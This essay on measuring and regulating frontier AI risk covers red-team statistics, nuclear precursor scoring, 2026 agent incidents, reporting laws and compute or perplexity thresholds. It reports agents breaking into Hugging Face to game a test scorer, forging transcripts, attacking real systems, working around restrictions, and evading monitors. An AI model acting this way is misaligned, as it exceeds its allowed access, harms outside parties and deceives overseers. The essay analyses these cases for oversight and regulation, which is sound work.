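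Skilled attackers can get more evidence from fewer trials. If a red team succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and only 10% of safe ones, a failure against a new model multiplies the odds that the model is safe by nine (0.9 ÷ 0.1), and two independent failures multiply them by 81. If the team instead succeeded against 85% of safe models, each failure would multiply the odds by only 1.5. Kaur's figures are illustrative, but they show why a high success rate isn't enough to make a red team informative. To measure its success rate against dangerous models, the team would have to practice on one known to have the dangerous ability, and Kaur found that developers almost never report such a rate.

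The whole campaign counts as one trial in this calculation, even if the team tries a hundred prompts, because the team chooses each prompt based on the last response. An independent second trial would require a different team to start from the beginning.

### Why AI breaks the assumptions

All these formulas require that the system stays the same, that trials are independent, and that future conditions match those under which the record was collected. Frontier models meet none of these requirements.

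Developers often replace a model within months. A model used for six months contributes half a model-year, so 30,000 clean model-years would take 60,000 such models. A regulator could pool the records of successive versions, and *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes conservative Bayesian methods that do this for driverless cars. One of these methods assumes that the new version improves on the old. An improved car usually crashes less, but a new AI model may be better at biology, which makes it more useful and also more dangerous if misused, so its predecessor's clean record is a poor guide to its safety.

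The same paper describes staged deployment, in which a company starts with limited use and expands as its record without catastrophes grows. This keeps the early risk small when harm is roughly proportional to use. It helps less if one early user could cause a catastrophe.

Failures also tend to cluster. Test prompts often consist of many variations on a few templates, and a model that refuses one variation will probably refuse the others. If the prompts come in groups of m, and ρ measures how closely results within a group agree (from 0 to 1), the usual correction divides the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With groups of ten and ρ = 0.1, AdvBench's 520 prompts are equivalent to about 274 independent ones, and the upper bound rises from 0.57% to roughly 1.1%. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) extends conservative Bayesian inference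 to such cases, but the assessor must then also supply prior beliefs about the correlation.

The correction matters much more for copies of a single model. They share every flaw, so a newly discovered attack that works on one will work on all. A million copies that have never been exposed to that attack provide hardly more evidence about it than one copy. Models from different companies are not fully independent either. Littlewood and Strigini cite experiments in which separate teams wrote programs for the same task, and the programs failed together more often than they would have by chance. This was partly because some inputs are hard for everyone. Frontier developers use similar methods and overlapping data, so one attack may well work on several companies' models.

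Attackers can also choose when to act. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (Singh, 2026) proves that no finite assessment can rule out an attacker who waits until the system is certified before interfering.

The test inputs may not resemble real use. Kaur compared the prompts in AdvBench and another benchmark, HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries. On one measure of similarity, the benchmark prompts scored 0.18 with each other but only 0.057 with the real queries. The real queries were mostly ordinary questions, so the comparison doesn't show how closely the benchmarks match real attacks, and Kaur knows of no large public collection of attacks to compare them with. Even with perfect statistics, a clean result limits the harm rate only on the kinds of prompts in the test, and a model could still fail on every prompt of a kind that the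 test left out.

For AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, the meaning of a clean result depends on what happens after a failure. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) considers a dangerous task with four steps, such as an agent setting up its own computing infrastructure. Testers give the agent ten attempts at each step, starting from the beginning of that step, and it fails all 40. At 97.5% confidence, its success rate on every step could still be as high as 8.8%.

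- If any failure sends the agent back to the start, it must complete four steps in a row. The chance of doing so from a given starting point is 0.088^4, or about 6 in 100,000. The agent can make 169 attempts at individual steps before its chance of finishing the task could exceed 1%.
- If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, it only needs four successes in total. Its chance of finishing could exceed 1% after just 10 attempts.

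If the agent can save its work, or a person restarts it from where it stopped, the same test could therefore cover only 10 attempts instead of 169. Both figures also depend on the assumption that the agent does no better in the real world than it did from the testers' prepared starting points, which the test can't establish.

### Why driverless cars are easier to measure

Driverless cars also run on complex software that changes often, yet there is good statistical evidence about their safety because ordinary drivers injure people often enough for researchers to count. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. They were involved in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with an estimated 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas, a reduction of 82%. That is about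 182 crashes, where human drivers would have had about 1,020 over the same distance.

For crashes that caused serious injury or death, the reduction was 95%, or roughly 3 crashes instead of 58. A count this small is imprecise, but the upper end of its 95% confidence interval is only about 9, so chance can't explain the difference.

Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which is independent of Waymo, reached a similar conclusion with a different method. For *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read descriptions of crashes from 2021 to 2024 and kept those that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's rate of such crashes was 68% below that of human drivers. Injury crashes were 81% less frequent, according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). The researchers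 could calculate crash rates only for Waymo, because other companies must report crashes but not mileage.

The comparison leaves out freeways, and Waymo's cities get little snow. The human figures include drunk and distracted drivers, so the result doesn't show that a Waymo car is safer than a careful, sober person. Waymo also combines the miles from all its software versions, because each version has too few on its own. The good record of earlier versions could therefore hide a dangerous flaw in the latest one for a while.

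The rule of three also applies to fatal crashes. Waymo does not compare these separately because it hasn't yet driven enough miles to get a statistically significant result. Suppose human drivers have one fatal crash per 100 million miles. A driver with that rate would average 2.7 fatal crashes over Waymo's mileage and have a 6.6% chance of having none. Even if Waymo had no fatal crashes, its record would therefore fall just short of showing, with 95% confidence, that its rate was lower than the human one. To show that its fatal crashes were 80% rarer, Waymo would need to drive 1.5 billion miles without one.

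The 50 million miles in the IIHS data were enough to show a large reduction in injuries, but too few to show whether fatal crashes were also rarer. The data contain no fatal crashes, but the rule of three still puts the upper bound on the fatal crash rate at 6 per 100 million miles, six times the illustrative human rate.

Waymo has tried to fill the gap by reconstructing real fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in a simulator. Its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. The fall in injuries is also indirect evidence about deaths, since both result from collisions and researchers have long records of how the two are related. A regulator of frontier models who counted lesser events instead would first have to establish a similar relationship between those events and catastrophes.

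## Counting near-misses and other precursor events

Nuclear regulators also have to judge the risk of disasters that almost never happen. Since 1979 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has studied precursors, which are events that completed part of a path to a catastrophe without causing one. A near-miss is a precursor that came close to causing one. The NRC counts these events and estimates, for each one, the probability that it would have damaged the reactor core, given what had already failed.

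### How the NRC scores an event

Suppose a plant loses its outside power supply and needs one of two diesel generators to keep cooling the core. In this invented example, each generator independently fails to start 2% of the time, and if neither works, the operators have a 95% chance of restoring power before the core overheats. With both generators in service, the probability of core damage after the power cut is 0.02 × 0.02 × 0.05, or 2 in 100,000. With one out for repair, it is 0.02 × 0.05, or 1 in 1,000. By this measure, the power cut is 50 times as serious when one generator is out, even if the other starts and the core is undamaged.

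Real analyses follow this logic with many more branches. According to the *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024), plant owners file one or two hundred reports of abnormal events a year, and an initial screening removes about 85% of them. For the rest, an analyst can enter the failures that occurred into a computer model of the specific plant and recalculate the probability of core damage. The analyst also looks for faults that overlapped in time, because two minor faults can be dangerous together. An event generally counts as a precursor if the probability is at least 1 in a million, and as a significant precursor if it is at least 1 in 1,000.

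In 2024 the analysts examined 24 events from 165 reports and identified nine precursors, plus a tenth found through an inspection. NRC's *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025) lists 74 precursors for the decade from 2015, the lowest ten-year total since the program began. Two of the 74 account for about 65% of the total risk, but a simple count would give them the same weight as any other two.

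One of the highest scores, 0.4, belongs to a 1975 fire at Browns Ferry in Alabama, which started when an engineer used a candle to look for air leaks. The fire burned cables and disabled one reactor's emergency cooling. A relief valve that stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in 1977 scored 0.001. Eighteen months later, the same kind of valve stuck open at Three Mile Island, and part of the core melted. The NRC calculated the Davis-Besse score afterwards, because the program did not exist in 1977. If it had, other plants might have been warned.

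Scored precursors can provide evidence much sooner than a record without catastrophes. *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment* (Sattison, 2004) reports that the program used the 169 precursors from 1969 to 1979 to estimate a rate of 2.3 severe core-damage accidents per 1,000 reactor-years. For 1980 and 1981, after regulators ordered changes in response to Three Mile Island, the estimate was 0.16 per 1,000. The yearly number of precursors had not fallen, but the events had become less dangerous. American reactors have since run for roughly 4,500 reactor-years without another such accident. The first rate would have meant about ten accidents in that time, and the second less than one, so the later estimate looks about right even though it was based on only two years of data.

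### A worked example for AI

The same arithmetic works for AI if someone can supply the probabilities. The figures below are invented and cover the whole frontier industry for one year.

| Type of event | Number of events | Chance that each leads to catastrophe | Contribution to yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent works around a restriction | 400 | 1 in 10 million | 0.00004 |
| An agent breaks into an outside system | 16 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.00016 |
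| Many agents coordinate an attack and hide some of the evidence | 1 | 3 in 10,000 | 0.00030 |
| Total | 417 | | 0.00050 |

The total risk is one catastrophe every 2,000 years, five times the illustrative industry budget of one every 10,000 years. The 400 minor events are 96% of the events counted but contribute only 8% of the risk.

If the probabilities could all be ten times too high or too low, the total could be anything from one catastrophe every 20,000 years to one every 200. The industry would be using half its budget at the low end and fifty times its budget at the high end. Counting the events more carefully would not narrow this range, because the uncertainty is in the probabilities.

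Nuclear analysts can estimate these probabilities because engineers have tested the same kinds of pumps, valves and generators for decades and know roughly how an accident would unfold. Yet in 1990 they identified 28 precursors and set aside another 53 potentially significant events that they found impractical to analyze or knew too little about. Nobody has a comparable model of how an AI agent's break-in would lead to a catastrophe, so for now most AI incidents would also be set aside. A regulator could still sort them into rough classes of severity, which is enough to decide what to investigate first but not whether an industry is within its risk budget.

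### Do small accidents predict large ones?

Counting lesser events is useful only if they share causes with the catastrophe. The best-known version of this idea comes from Herbert Heinrich, an American writer on industrial safety, who concluded in the 1930s that for every major workplace injury there are 29 minor injuries and 300 accidents without injury. Safety managers usually draw this ratio as a triangle, with the major injury at the top.

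In *New Findings on Serious Injury and Fatality Prevention*, Krause (2010) separates two claims in the triangle. The first, which hardly anyone disputes, is that minor injuries are more common than serious ones. The second is that reducing minor injuries by 20% will also reduce serious ones by 20%. A study published by the American Society of Safety Professionals confirmed the first claim but found that the ratio varied between companies. Only a small percentage of the less serious injuries could have become serious.

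Yorio and Moore (2018), in *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle*, tested the idea on 27,446 American mines between 2000 and 2012. They checked whether accidents at a mine in one year predicted a death there in the next. The table shows how much each additional incident multiplied the odds of a death the following year.

| Incident in the previous year | On its own | Allowing for hours worked and the other incidents |
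|---|---|---|
| Permanently disabling injury | 6.63 | 1.37 |
| Injury with lost or restricted workdays | 1.10 | 1.01 (not significant) |
| Other reportable injury | 1.19 | 1.01 (not significant) |
| Reportable accident without injury | 1.08 | 1.02 |

In the middle column, every type of incident predicts deaths. Much of this is due to size, since mines with more hours worked have more accidents of every kind. In the last column, the two less serious kinds of injury barely predict deaths. Accidents without injury still weakly predict them, perhaps because the ones mines must report include roof falls, gas explosions and trapped workers, which could easily have killed someone. The difference between 1.01 and 1.02 is too small to prove this explanation. Yorio and Moore concluded that the triangle exists, but that its shape depends on how researchers classify injuries.

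Confusing the two kinds of accident can be fatal in a large industrial company. In March 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured 180. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board (2007) found that BP executives had relied too much on injury statistics to judge the safety of their plants. Managers had focused their safety efforts mainly on preventing slips, falls and vehicle accidents, while the condition of the equipment got worse. The injury statistics did not include the earlier warnings of the explosion. The drum that overflowed that day had released flammable vapor at least eight times before, and the refinery had investigated only three of those releases.

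The AI counterpart of slips and falls might be offensive replies, or tricks that make a chatbot swear. Developers have good reasons to reduce these, but nobody has shown that doing so makes an agent less likely to break into a computer system. A precursor count for AI should include only events that could plausibly lead to catastrophe.

### The agent incidents of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was putting through a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate, two of them from the independent evaluator METR. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to work in isolation. About 1,200 of them exchanged messages through a shared software repository,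 and about 700 joined the attack. Many had mistakenly been given impossible tasks and were looking for a way to cheat. The agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. Some also made their transcripts show a different command from the one they had run. The investigators found such forgeries, all of them small, in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated.

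Anthropic, another leading developer, also disclosed incidents that month. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported that a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left a test environment connected to the internet. The models, which had been told they were in a simulation, attacked real systems. On 9 October, Anthropic published another report on unintended actions its Claude models had taken on real websites, mostly by working around a restriction. By mid-October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehavior by its agents, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) described one incident in which an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme.

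To decide which of these events were precursors, an analyst needs a path to compare them with. A simple path to loss of control might have four steps: an agent exceeds the limits of its task, gains access to outside systems, hides what it is doing, and keeps running when its operators try to stop it.

- The Hugging Face agents completed the first two steps and part of the third. Their coordination also let them achieve things that no single agent could have managed. But their aims did not go beyond the test, as far as the investigators could tell, and activity on the message board dropped as their runs ended.
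- The Anthropic models in the July incidents gained access to outside systems, but only because someone had left the connection open. Anthropic says that each incident involved a single copy of Claude, that Claude never tried to hide evidence, and that in some cases it tried to stop the task.
- The Medicare breach completed the second step. The Australian prime minister said its direct effects were minor.
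- The cases in Anthropic's October report mostly completed the first step, and an analyst would have to score them one by one. The same is true of OpenAI's 19 cases, because the total alone gives no idea of how serious they were.

None of these accounts describes the fourth step. They also provide almost no evidence about catastrophic misuse, because no human attacker was involved. A precursor to catastrophic misuse would be, for example, a user getting past a model's safeguards and obtaining a usable part of a weapon recipe.

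Even people who know the details disagree about how severe an incident is. Writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, called the Hugging Face attack "a major warning shot" that "might be the last one we get".

Unlike nuclear analysts, who can't rerun a real accident, AI investigators can return to the moment before a critical step in an agent's transcript, change the circumstances and see what the model does. Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos 5, one of the models involved in its July incidents. When researchers edited the transcript to make it clearer that the target was real, the model acknowledged that real harm was more likely and still attacked. A thousand replays could show whether a model takes the critical step half the time or one time in a hundred. To show that it takes the step less than once in 100,000 times,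 investigators would need about 300,000 replays in which it never did. Replays can't show how the outside world would have responded.

### What developers have to report

American nuclear plants have to report failures of safety equipment even if nothing else goes wrong. The AI laws mostly require reports only after harm has occurred. SB 53 lists four kinds of "critical safety incident". Theft of a model's weights (the files that contain the trained model) and loss of control count only if they lead to death or bodily injury. The third kind is harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized. The fourth, a model deceiving its developer under the conditions described earlier, is the only one that doesn't require harm. The Hugging Face attack injured nobody, so it would not count as loss of control under the law. Whether the forged transcripts would count as deception is open to argument.

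California's developers have 15 days to report to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to notify law enforcement if the threat is imminent, according to an analysis prepared for the California Legislature. New York allows 72 hours, and reports go to an office in its Department of Financial Services. Illinois follows California's general pattern.

The EU's Code of Practice has a broader list of triggers, each with its own deadline. Signatories report to the European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. They have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights. A serious cyberattack by a model can therefore be reportable even if nobody is hurt, which makes the Code the closest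 of these texts to a precursor rule.

The public will learn little from individual reports in California. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* explains that these reports are exempt from public-records requests and that the emergency office will publish only anonymized totals. Its first yearly report is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. Because SB 53's triggers are so narrow, the total could well be zero even in a year with several break-ins. To get precursor data, legislators would have to require reports of completed steps, such as unauthorized access to an outside system or the disabling of a monitor, whether or not they caused harm.

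### Why a count can rise

A developer's reported break-ins can rise even if its agents have not become more dangerous. The invented figures below show how reports could go from 5 last year to 30 this year in that case.

| | Last year | This year |
|---|---|---|
| Agent runs | 10 million | 40 million |
| Actual break-ins | 20 | 40 |
| Share that monitors detect | 25% | 75% |
| Reported break-ins | 5 | 30 |
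| Actual break-ins per million runs | 2 | 1 |

The reported count rose sixfold while the rate per run fell by half. The actual number of break-ins doubled, so whether this was an improvement depends on which the regulator wants to limit, the risk per run or the total risk.

Developers are improving their monitoring in this way. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that detects when a model is trying to escape a test environment and blocks the action before it runs. A developer that installs such a tool will probably record more attempts and fewer successes, so it should report the two separately.

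The right denominator for an incident rate is hard to choose. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports four incidents, or about one per 120 million transcripts. But all four came from tests that one outside partner had built. Dividing instead by the roughly 141,000 transcripts in Anthropic's July review gives about one in 35,000, a rate 3,400 times as high. In most of the 481 million transcripts, the model probably had no opportunity to break into anything, and including them is the main reason the lower rate looks reassuring.

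The count also depends on the unit. The Hugging Face attack could be one incident or 700, depending on whether attacks or agents are counted, so it could look much better or far worse than 20 separate break-ins by single agents. A useful report would at least give the number of agent runs, how long they lasted, what access the agents had and how many runs the developer monitored. It would also need to give the share of real incidents that the monitors catch. A regulator could estimate that share by planting staged incidents among the transcripts and counting how many the developer finds.

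The NRC has also struggled with consistency. Sattison warns against inferring long-term trends from the program's reports because analysts changed their selection criteria and risk models so often.

### Why counts make poor pass marks

If a regulator allowed each developer ten incidents a year, a developer that had found ten by September would have a good reason to scan fewer transcripts or to describe the next attack as a test error. The most careful developer might well fail the standard because it found more incidents, while a careless one passed.

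Aviation avoids this by protecting people who report. Since 1976, American pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics have been able to send confidential reports of mistakes and hazards to NASA, which removes the names before sharing the information. Someone who promptly reports an unintentional violation can usually avoid a fine or a suspended license, though the protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents. Investigators can therefore learn about confusing runway signs and misheard instructions without waiting for a crash. But the totals can't measure safety, because reporting is voluntary. An airport with many reports may have dangerous runways or just conscientious pilots.

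Governments have similar worries about disclosure. A working paper for the Assembly of ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency, proposes collecting precursor rates by region, without identifying countries, to address confidentiality concerns.

Nuclear plants would find it harder to hide an event than AI developers would. Sattison calls the plants' compliance with reporting rules "virtually absolute" because the NRC keeps inspectors permanently at every plant and the penalties for not reporting are severe. AI developers have no resident inspectors, and outsiders mostly learn what the developers choose to publish. The Australian government did not hear about the June breach of its Medicare portal until September.

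Even outside investigators feel the pressure. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge in their report that a critical account could discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again, and that this affected some of their decisions in drafting and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions. An investigator with a legal right of access would not need to be invited back.

Protecting reports could let a reckless developer escape punishment by confessing. The usual answer is to punish developers for concealing incidents rather than for the number they report, and to require an investigation of every serious event. SB 53 already allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer fails to report an incident. The developer would remain liable for any harm, and for recklessness that the investigation revealed. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*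 reports that METR thinks an investigation should cover, among other things, whether particular training runs encouraged the behavior and whether the planned fixes would address the cause. METR accepts that a full inquiry could take weeks or months, so a shorter one might have to establish the basic facts first.

A ban on concealing incidents does not affect a developer that never looks for them. A regulator could address this with a performance standard for detection, such as requiring monitors to find at least 90% of staged incidents. Real incidents may be harder to spot than staged ones, especially if an agent is hiding them, so passing would not prove that the monitors work as well in practice. But unlike a limit on the number of incidents, this standard would give developers a reason to look harder for them.

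## Choosing which models the standard covers

A limit on risk or a duty to detect incidents applies only to the models the law covers, so someone drafting a standard also needs a simpler measurement to decide which models must meet it. Testing every model for dangerous abilities would be the most direct way, but the tests are expensive and most models are harmless. Legislators have mostly sorted models by training compute instead.

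### Why laws count computation

A developer can estimate training compute in advance. A common rule of thumb is to multiply the number of parameters (the values that training adjusts) by the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training text, then multiply by six. A model with 500 billion parameters and 30 trillion tokens of text therefore needs about 6 × 500 billion × 30 trillion = 9 × 10^25 operations. An inspector can check this figure against the number of chips the developer used, their speed and how long they ran. Two engineers with the same records should get nearly the same figure, but they are unlikely to agree as closely on how dangerous the model is.

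That model would be nine times over the EU's line and just under California's.

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Line | More than 10^25 operations | More than 10^26 operations |
| What counts | All computation meant to improve the model before release, including fine-tuning (further training on selected material) and generating artificial training data | The original training run, plus later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications |
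| Above the line | The Act presumes that the model has high-impact capabilities, but the provider can argue that it poses no systemic risk | The model is a frontier model, and the developer cannot argue otherwise |
| Below the line | The European Commission can still designate the model | The model is not a frontier model |

Whether a law applies can depend on which computation it counts. Suppose the developer in the example follows the original training run with reinforcement learning, in which the model practices tasks and is rewarded for its successes. If this adds 20% to the computation, the total rises to 1.08 × 10^26, so SB 53 applies. If the developer instead uses that 20% to have an older model write training text for the new one, the EU counts it, but California's definition doesn't mention it.

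California's fixed scope is easier to apply. The EU's presumption lets the Commission and the provider correct the scope when it wrongly includes or excludes a model, although they may argue for a long time about what the model can do.

### How the line drifts

Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) combines results from many tests into a single scale of capability and uses it to estimate that the computation needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year. This is higher than earlier estimates but broadly consistent with them. At that rate, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today will take about 1.7 × 10^25 in a year and 2.8 × 10^24 in two. It will drop below California's threshold almost at once and below the EU's after about 15 months. If the computation needed fell only threefold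 a year, it would take about 25 months to drop below the EU's threshold. The rate may also differ between abilities, since a small new model can match an older one on reasoning tests and still know fewer facts.

To keep the threshold at the same level of capability, legislators would have to divide it by six every year. California's would fall to 4.6 × 10^23 operations after three years. If a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and costs $2.50 an hour to rent, a training run of that size costs about $800,000, which many universities could afford. The law would then cover many developers who are far from the frontier. The Commission can amend the EU's threshold itself. In California, the Department of Technology must advise the legislature every year, starting in 2027, on whether to change the definitions.

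Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 operations to train. Whether California's SB 53 excludes them depends on whether Kaplan counted the same training operations as the statute does. A LessWrong post, backslashN's *Shortform* (2026), reports that Anthropic's Sam McCandlish later confirmed that the figure includes reinforcement learning and all other training after the first stage. If so, most of the 2026 Claude models are not frontier models under California law.

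Anthropic is probably still covered, because one model above the threshold makes a company a frontier developer. A reply to the same post points out that Kaplan's statement doesn't rule out the largest Claude models having used more than 10^26. But SB 53 requires a published report only for each new frontier model, so Anthropic could release a highly capable model below the threshold without publishing a report. Many such models are presumably still above the EU's threshold, since a model that used a fifth of California's threshold would be at twice the EU's.

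Kaplan also wrote that public estimates of how much compute Anthropic used had typically been too high. Training compute is therefore easy to count only with the developer's records, and a regulator who relied on outside estimates could have covered the wrong models.

### What a training count leaves out

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) lists four ways to build a highly capable model while staying under a compute threshold. A developer can fine-tune a smaller existing model, reuse parts of existing models, enlarge a model that is already trained, or let the finished model do more computation each time someone uses it. Pistillo and Villalobos identified all four in earlier work.

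The first three reuse earlier training, so a law can cover them by adding the earlier computation to the total. SB 53 does this when a developer modifies a preceding model. It is less clear what happens when one company modifies another's model. The Commission's 2025 guidelines generally treat the second company as the provider of a new model only if its modification used more than a third of the computation that went into the original. If the original took 6 × 10^25 operations, the second company could add up to 2 × 10^25 without taking on a provider's duties, although a model trained from scratch with that much would be presumed to have high-impact capabilities.

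The fourth route involves no extra training, so no training count can include it. Suppose a model solves a problem in 10% of attempts. If a user lets it try 20 times, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.9^20, or 88%. Repeated attempts help only if the user can recognize the right answer, which is easy for working attack code and much harder for a recipe that needs a laboratory. A model can also spend longer reasoning about a single attempt. Ansari suggests that a capability that would normally take 10^26 operations of training might need only 10^24 if the model does enough computation at the time of use. Caputo (2025) warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that governments were writing laws around the scale of training just as developers turned to longer reasoning.

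Counting computation at the time of use would be difficult. The developer doesn't know before release how long users will let the model run, and checking each request raises privacy problems that checking a training run does not. Anyone who downloads a model can also run it on their own computers, where the regulator can't see how much computation they use. Ansari concludes that training thresholds are still useful for a first screening but aren't enough on their own.

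### Revenue, spending and relative capability

SB 53 already combines compute with a revenue test. A frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year counts as large and has to publish a safety framework. A smaller frontier developer still has to report serious incidents and publish basic information about its models. Revenue is easy to verify from a company's accounts, and better algorithms don't make the test out of date. But revenue indicates whether a company can afford to comply, not how dangerous its models are. A start-up that had raised $2 billion from investors but had no product yet would count as small.

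A spending test would catch that start-up. SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, covered models that took more than 10^26 operations to train and cost more than $100 million. A limit in dollars goes out of date even faster than one in operations, because computation also gets cheaper. If the price of computation halved over two years while algorithms improved sixfold a year, a capability that cost $100 million at the start would cost about $1.4 million at the end.

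A law could instead count all the computation a company uses to improve its models, including failed experiments and models it never releases. *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) proposes a definition of this work. The definition is meant to help slow AI progress, but the same total could determine which companies a standard covers. It would be harder to avoid than a limit on single training runs, since splitting one large run into several small ones would leave the total unchanged. Deciding which work counts is difficult, because a company could relabel research as safety work or product development. Westover and Sheffield would rather include some harmless work than miss work that advances capabilities, and they note that the simplest rule is to count everything.

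Relative tests compare a model with its competitors. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines frontier systems as those whose performance is no more than a year behind the best. The AI Act's definition of high-impact capabilities is also relative, with the compute threshold as a shortcut. A relative test keeps pace with better algorithms without a change in the law. However, developers may not know before training whether a new model will qualify, since that depends partly on what their competitors release.

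A more serious problem is that a relative test stops covering an old model when better ones appear, although the old model is still just as dangerous. Suppose a model can guide a novice through making a biological weapon. A year later it may be well behind the frontier, and the test would exempt it and every new model of the same ability. The drafter could fix this by keeping a model covered once it has qualified and covering any new model that matches its ability.

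A standard meant to prevent catastrophe should probably start by selecting companies. The law could cover any developer whose total computation or revenue is above a set level, and require it to report every model above a low compute threshold. The regulator would also need a power like the Commission's to add a model from a smaller developer. This would bring in some harmless models, but the burden is small if the developer only has to report them and the regulator then decides which need testing.

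### Measuring general capability by perplexity

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), proposed a measure in November that depends on how good a model is rather than how much computation went into it. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, with lower numbers for better predictions. Suppose a model predicts four tokens and gives the correct ones probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. The negative natural logarithms of these are 0.69, 1.39, 0.69 and 1.39, and their average, 1.04, is the log-perplexity. The perplexity is e^1.04, or about 2.8, so the model was as uncertain, on average, as someone choosing between 2.8 equally likely tokens. A model's pretraining loss is its log-perplexity after the first stage of training, before any reinforcement learning.

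Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross a limit until they can understand and monitor AI well enough to meet a stated milestone. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reported that a week later OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, also called for agreed limits, with safeguards required before each step up. OpenAI proposed limits on development, but a regulator could also use perplexity to decide which models a standard covers. A developer that matched an older model's predictions with a sixth of the computation would get the same perplexity, so efficiency gains would not make the threshold outdated, as they do with a compute threshold.

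Pachocki expects new transformative capabilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) examined OpenAI's figures for 13 models, measured on a fixed sample of the company's own code. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. Crossing Pachocki's range would have taken 11 months at the old rate but takes about seven weeks at the new one, so even a small error in setting the standard's threshold could matter.

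In his reply, Kaplan welcomed the data but raised three objections to using the measure as a limit. The first is that the measure doesn't capture what models gain from reinforcement learning. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the reply, gives these figures for OpenAI's models, with a general capability index beside the loss.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
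| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 has the lowest pretraining loss of the four models but ranks third on the index. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. Loss and capability also diverged for years at OpenAI. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) observes that pretraining loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. A compute threshold tracks capability better than pretraining loss does if it counts the compute used for reinforcement learning, as California's does.

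Kaplan's second objection is that developers can change a model's measured perplexity by how they train the model or format the test. A developer trying to stay outside a perplexity threshold would want its model to predict badly. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (2026), Larsen, Lifland and Westover give the example of a capable model that never outputs the letter Z. It gives any text containing that letter a probability of zero, so its perplexity is infinite. A subtler change could also work. If a model gives one correct token in every hundred a probability of one in a billion, its log-perplexity rises by about 0.21, enough to make a model that should score 0.69 look like GPT-4o. An auditor could catch this trick by examining the predictions or by undoing it with a little extra training, but other tricks may be harder to tell from ordinary design choices.

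Even honest scores from two companies may not be comparable. Davidmanheim (2026) points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, so that the negative logarithms of the probabilities each assigns to its tokens add up to 90. If one splits the passage into 100 tokens and the other into 130, their log-perplexities are 0.90 and 0.69. A regulator could correct for this by dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens, and by testing every model on the same secret text. Larsen and colleagues think an outside body could assemble such a text fairly easily.

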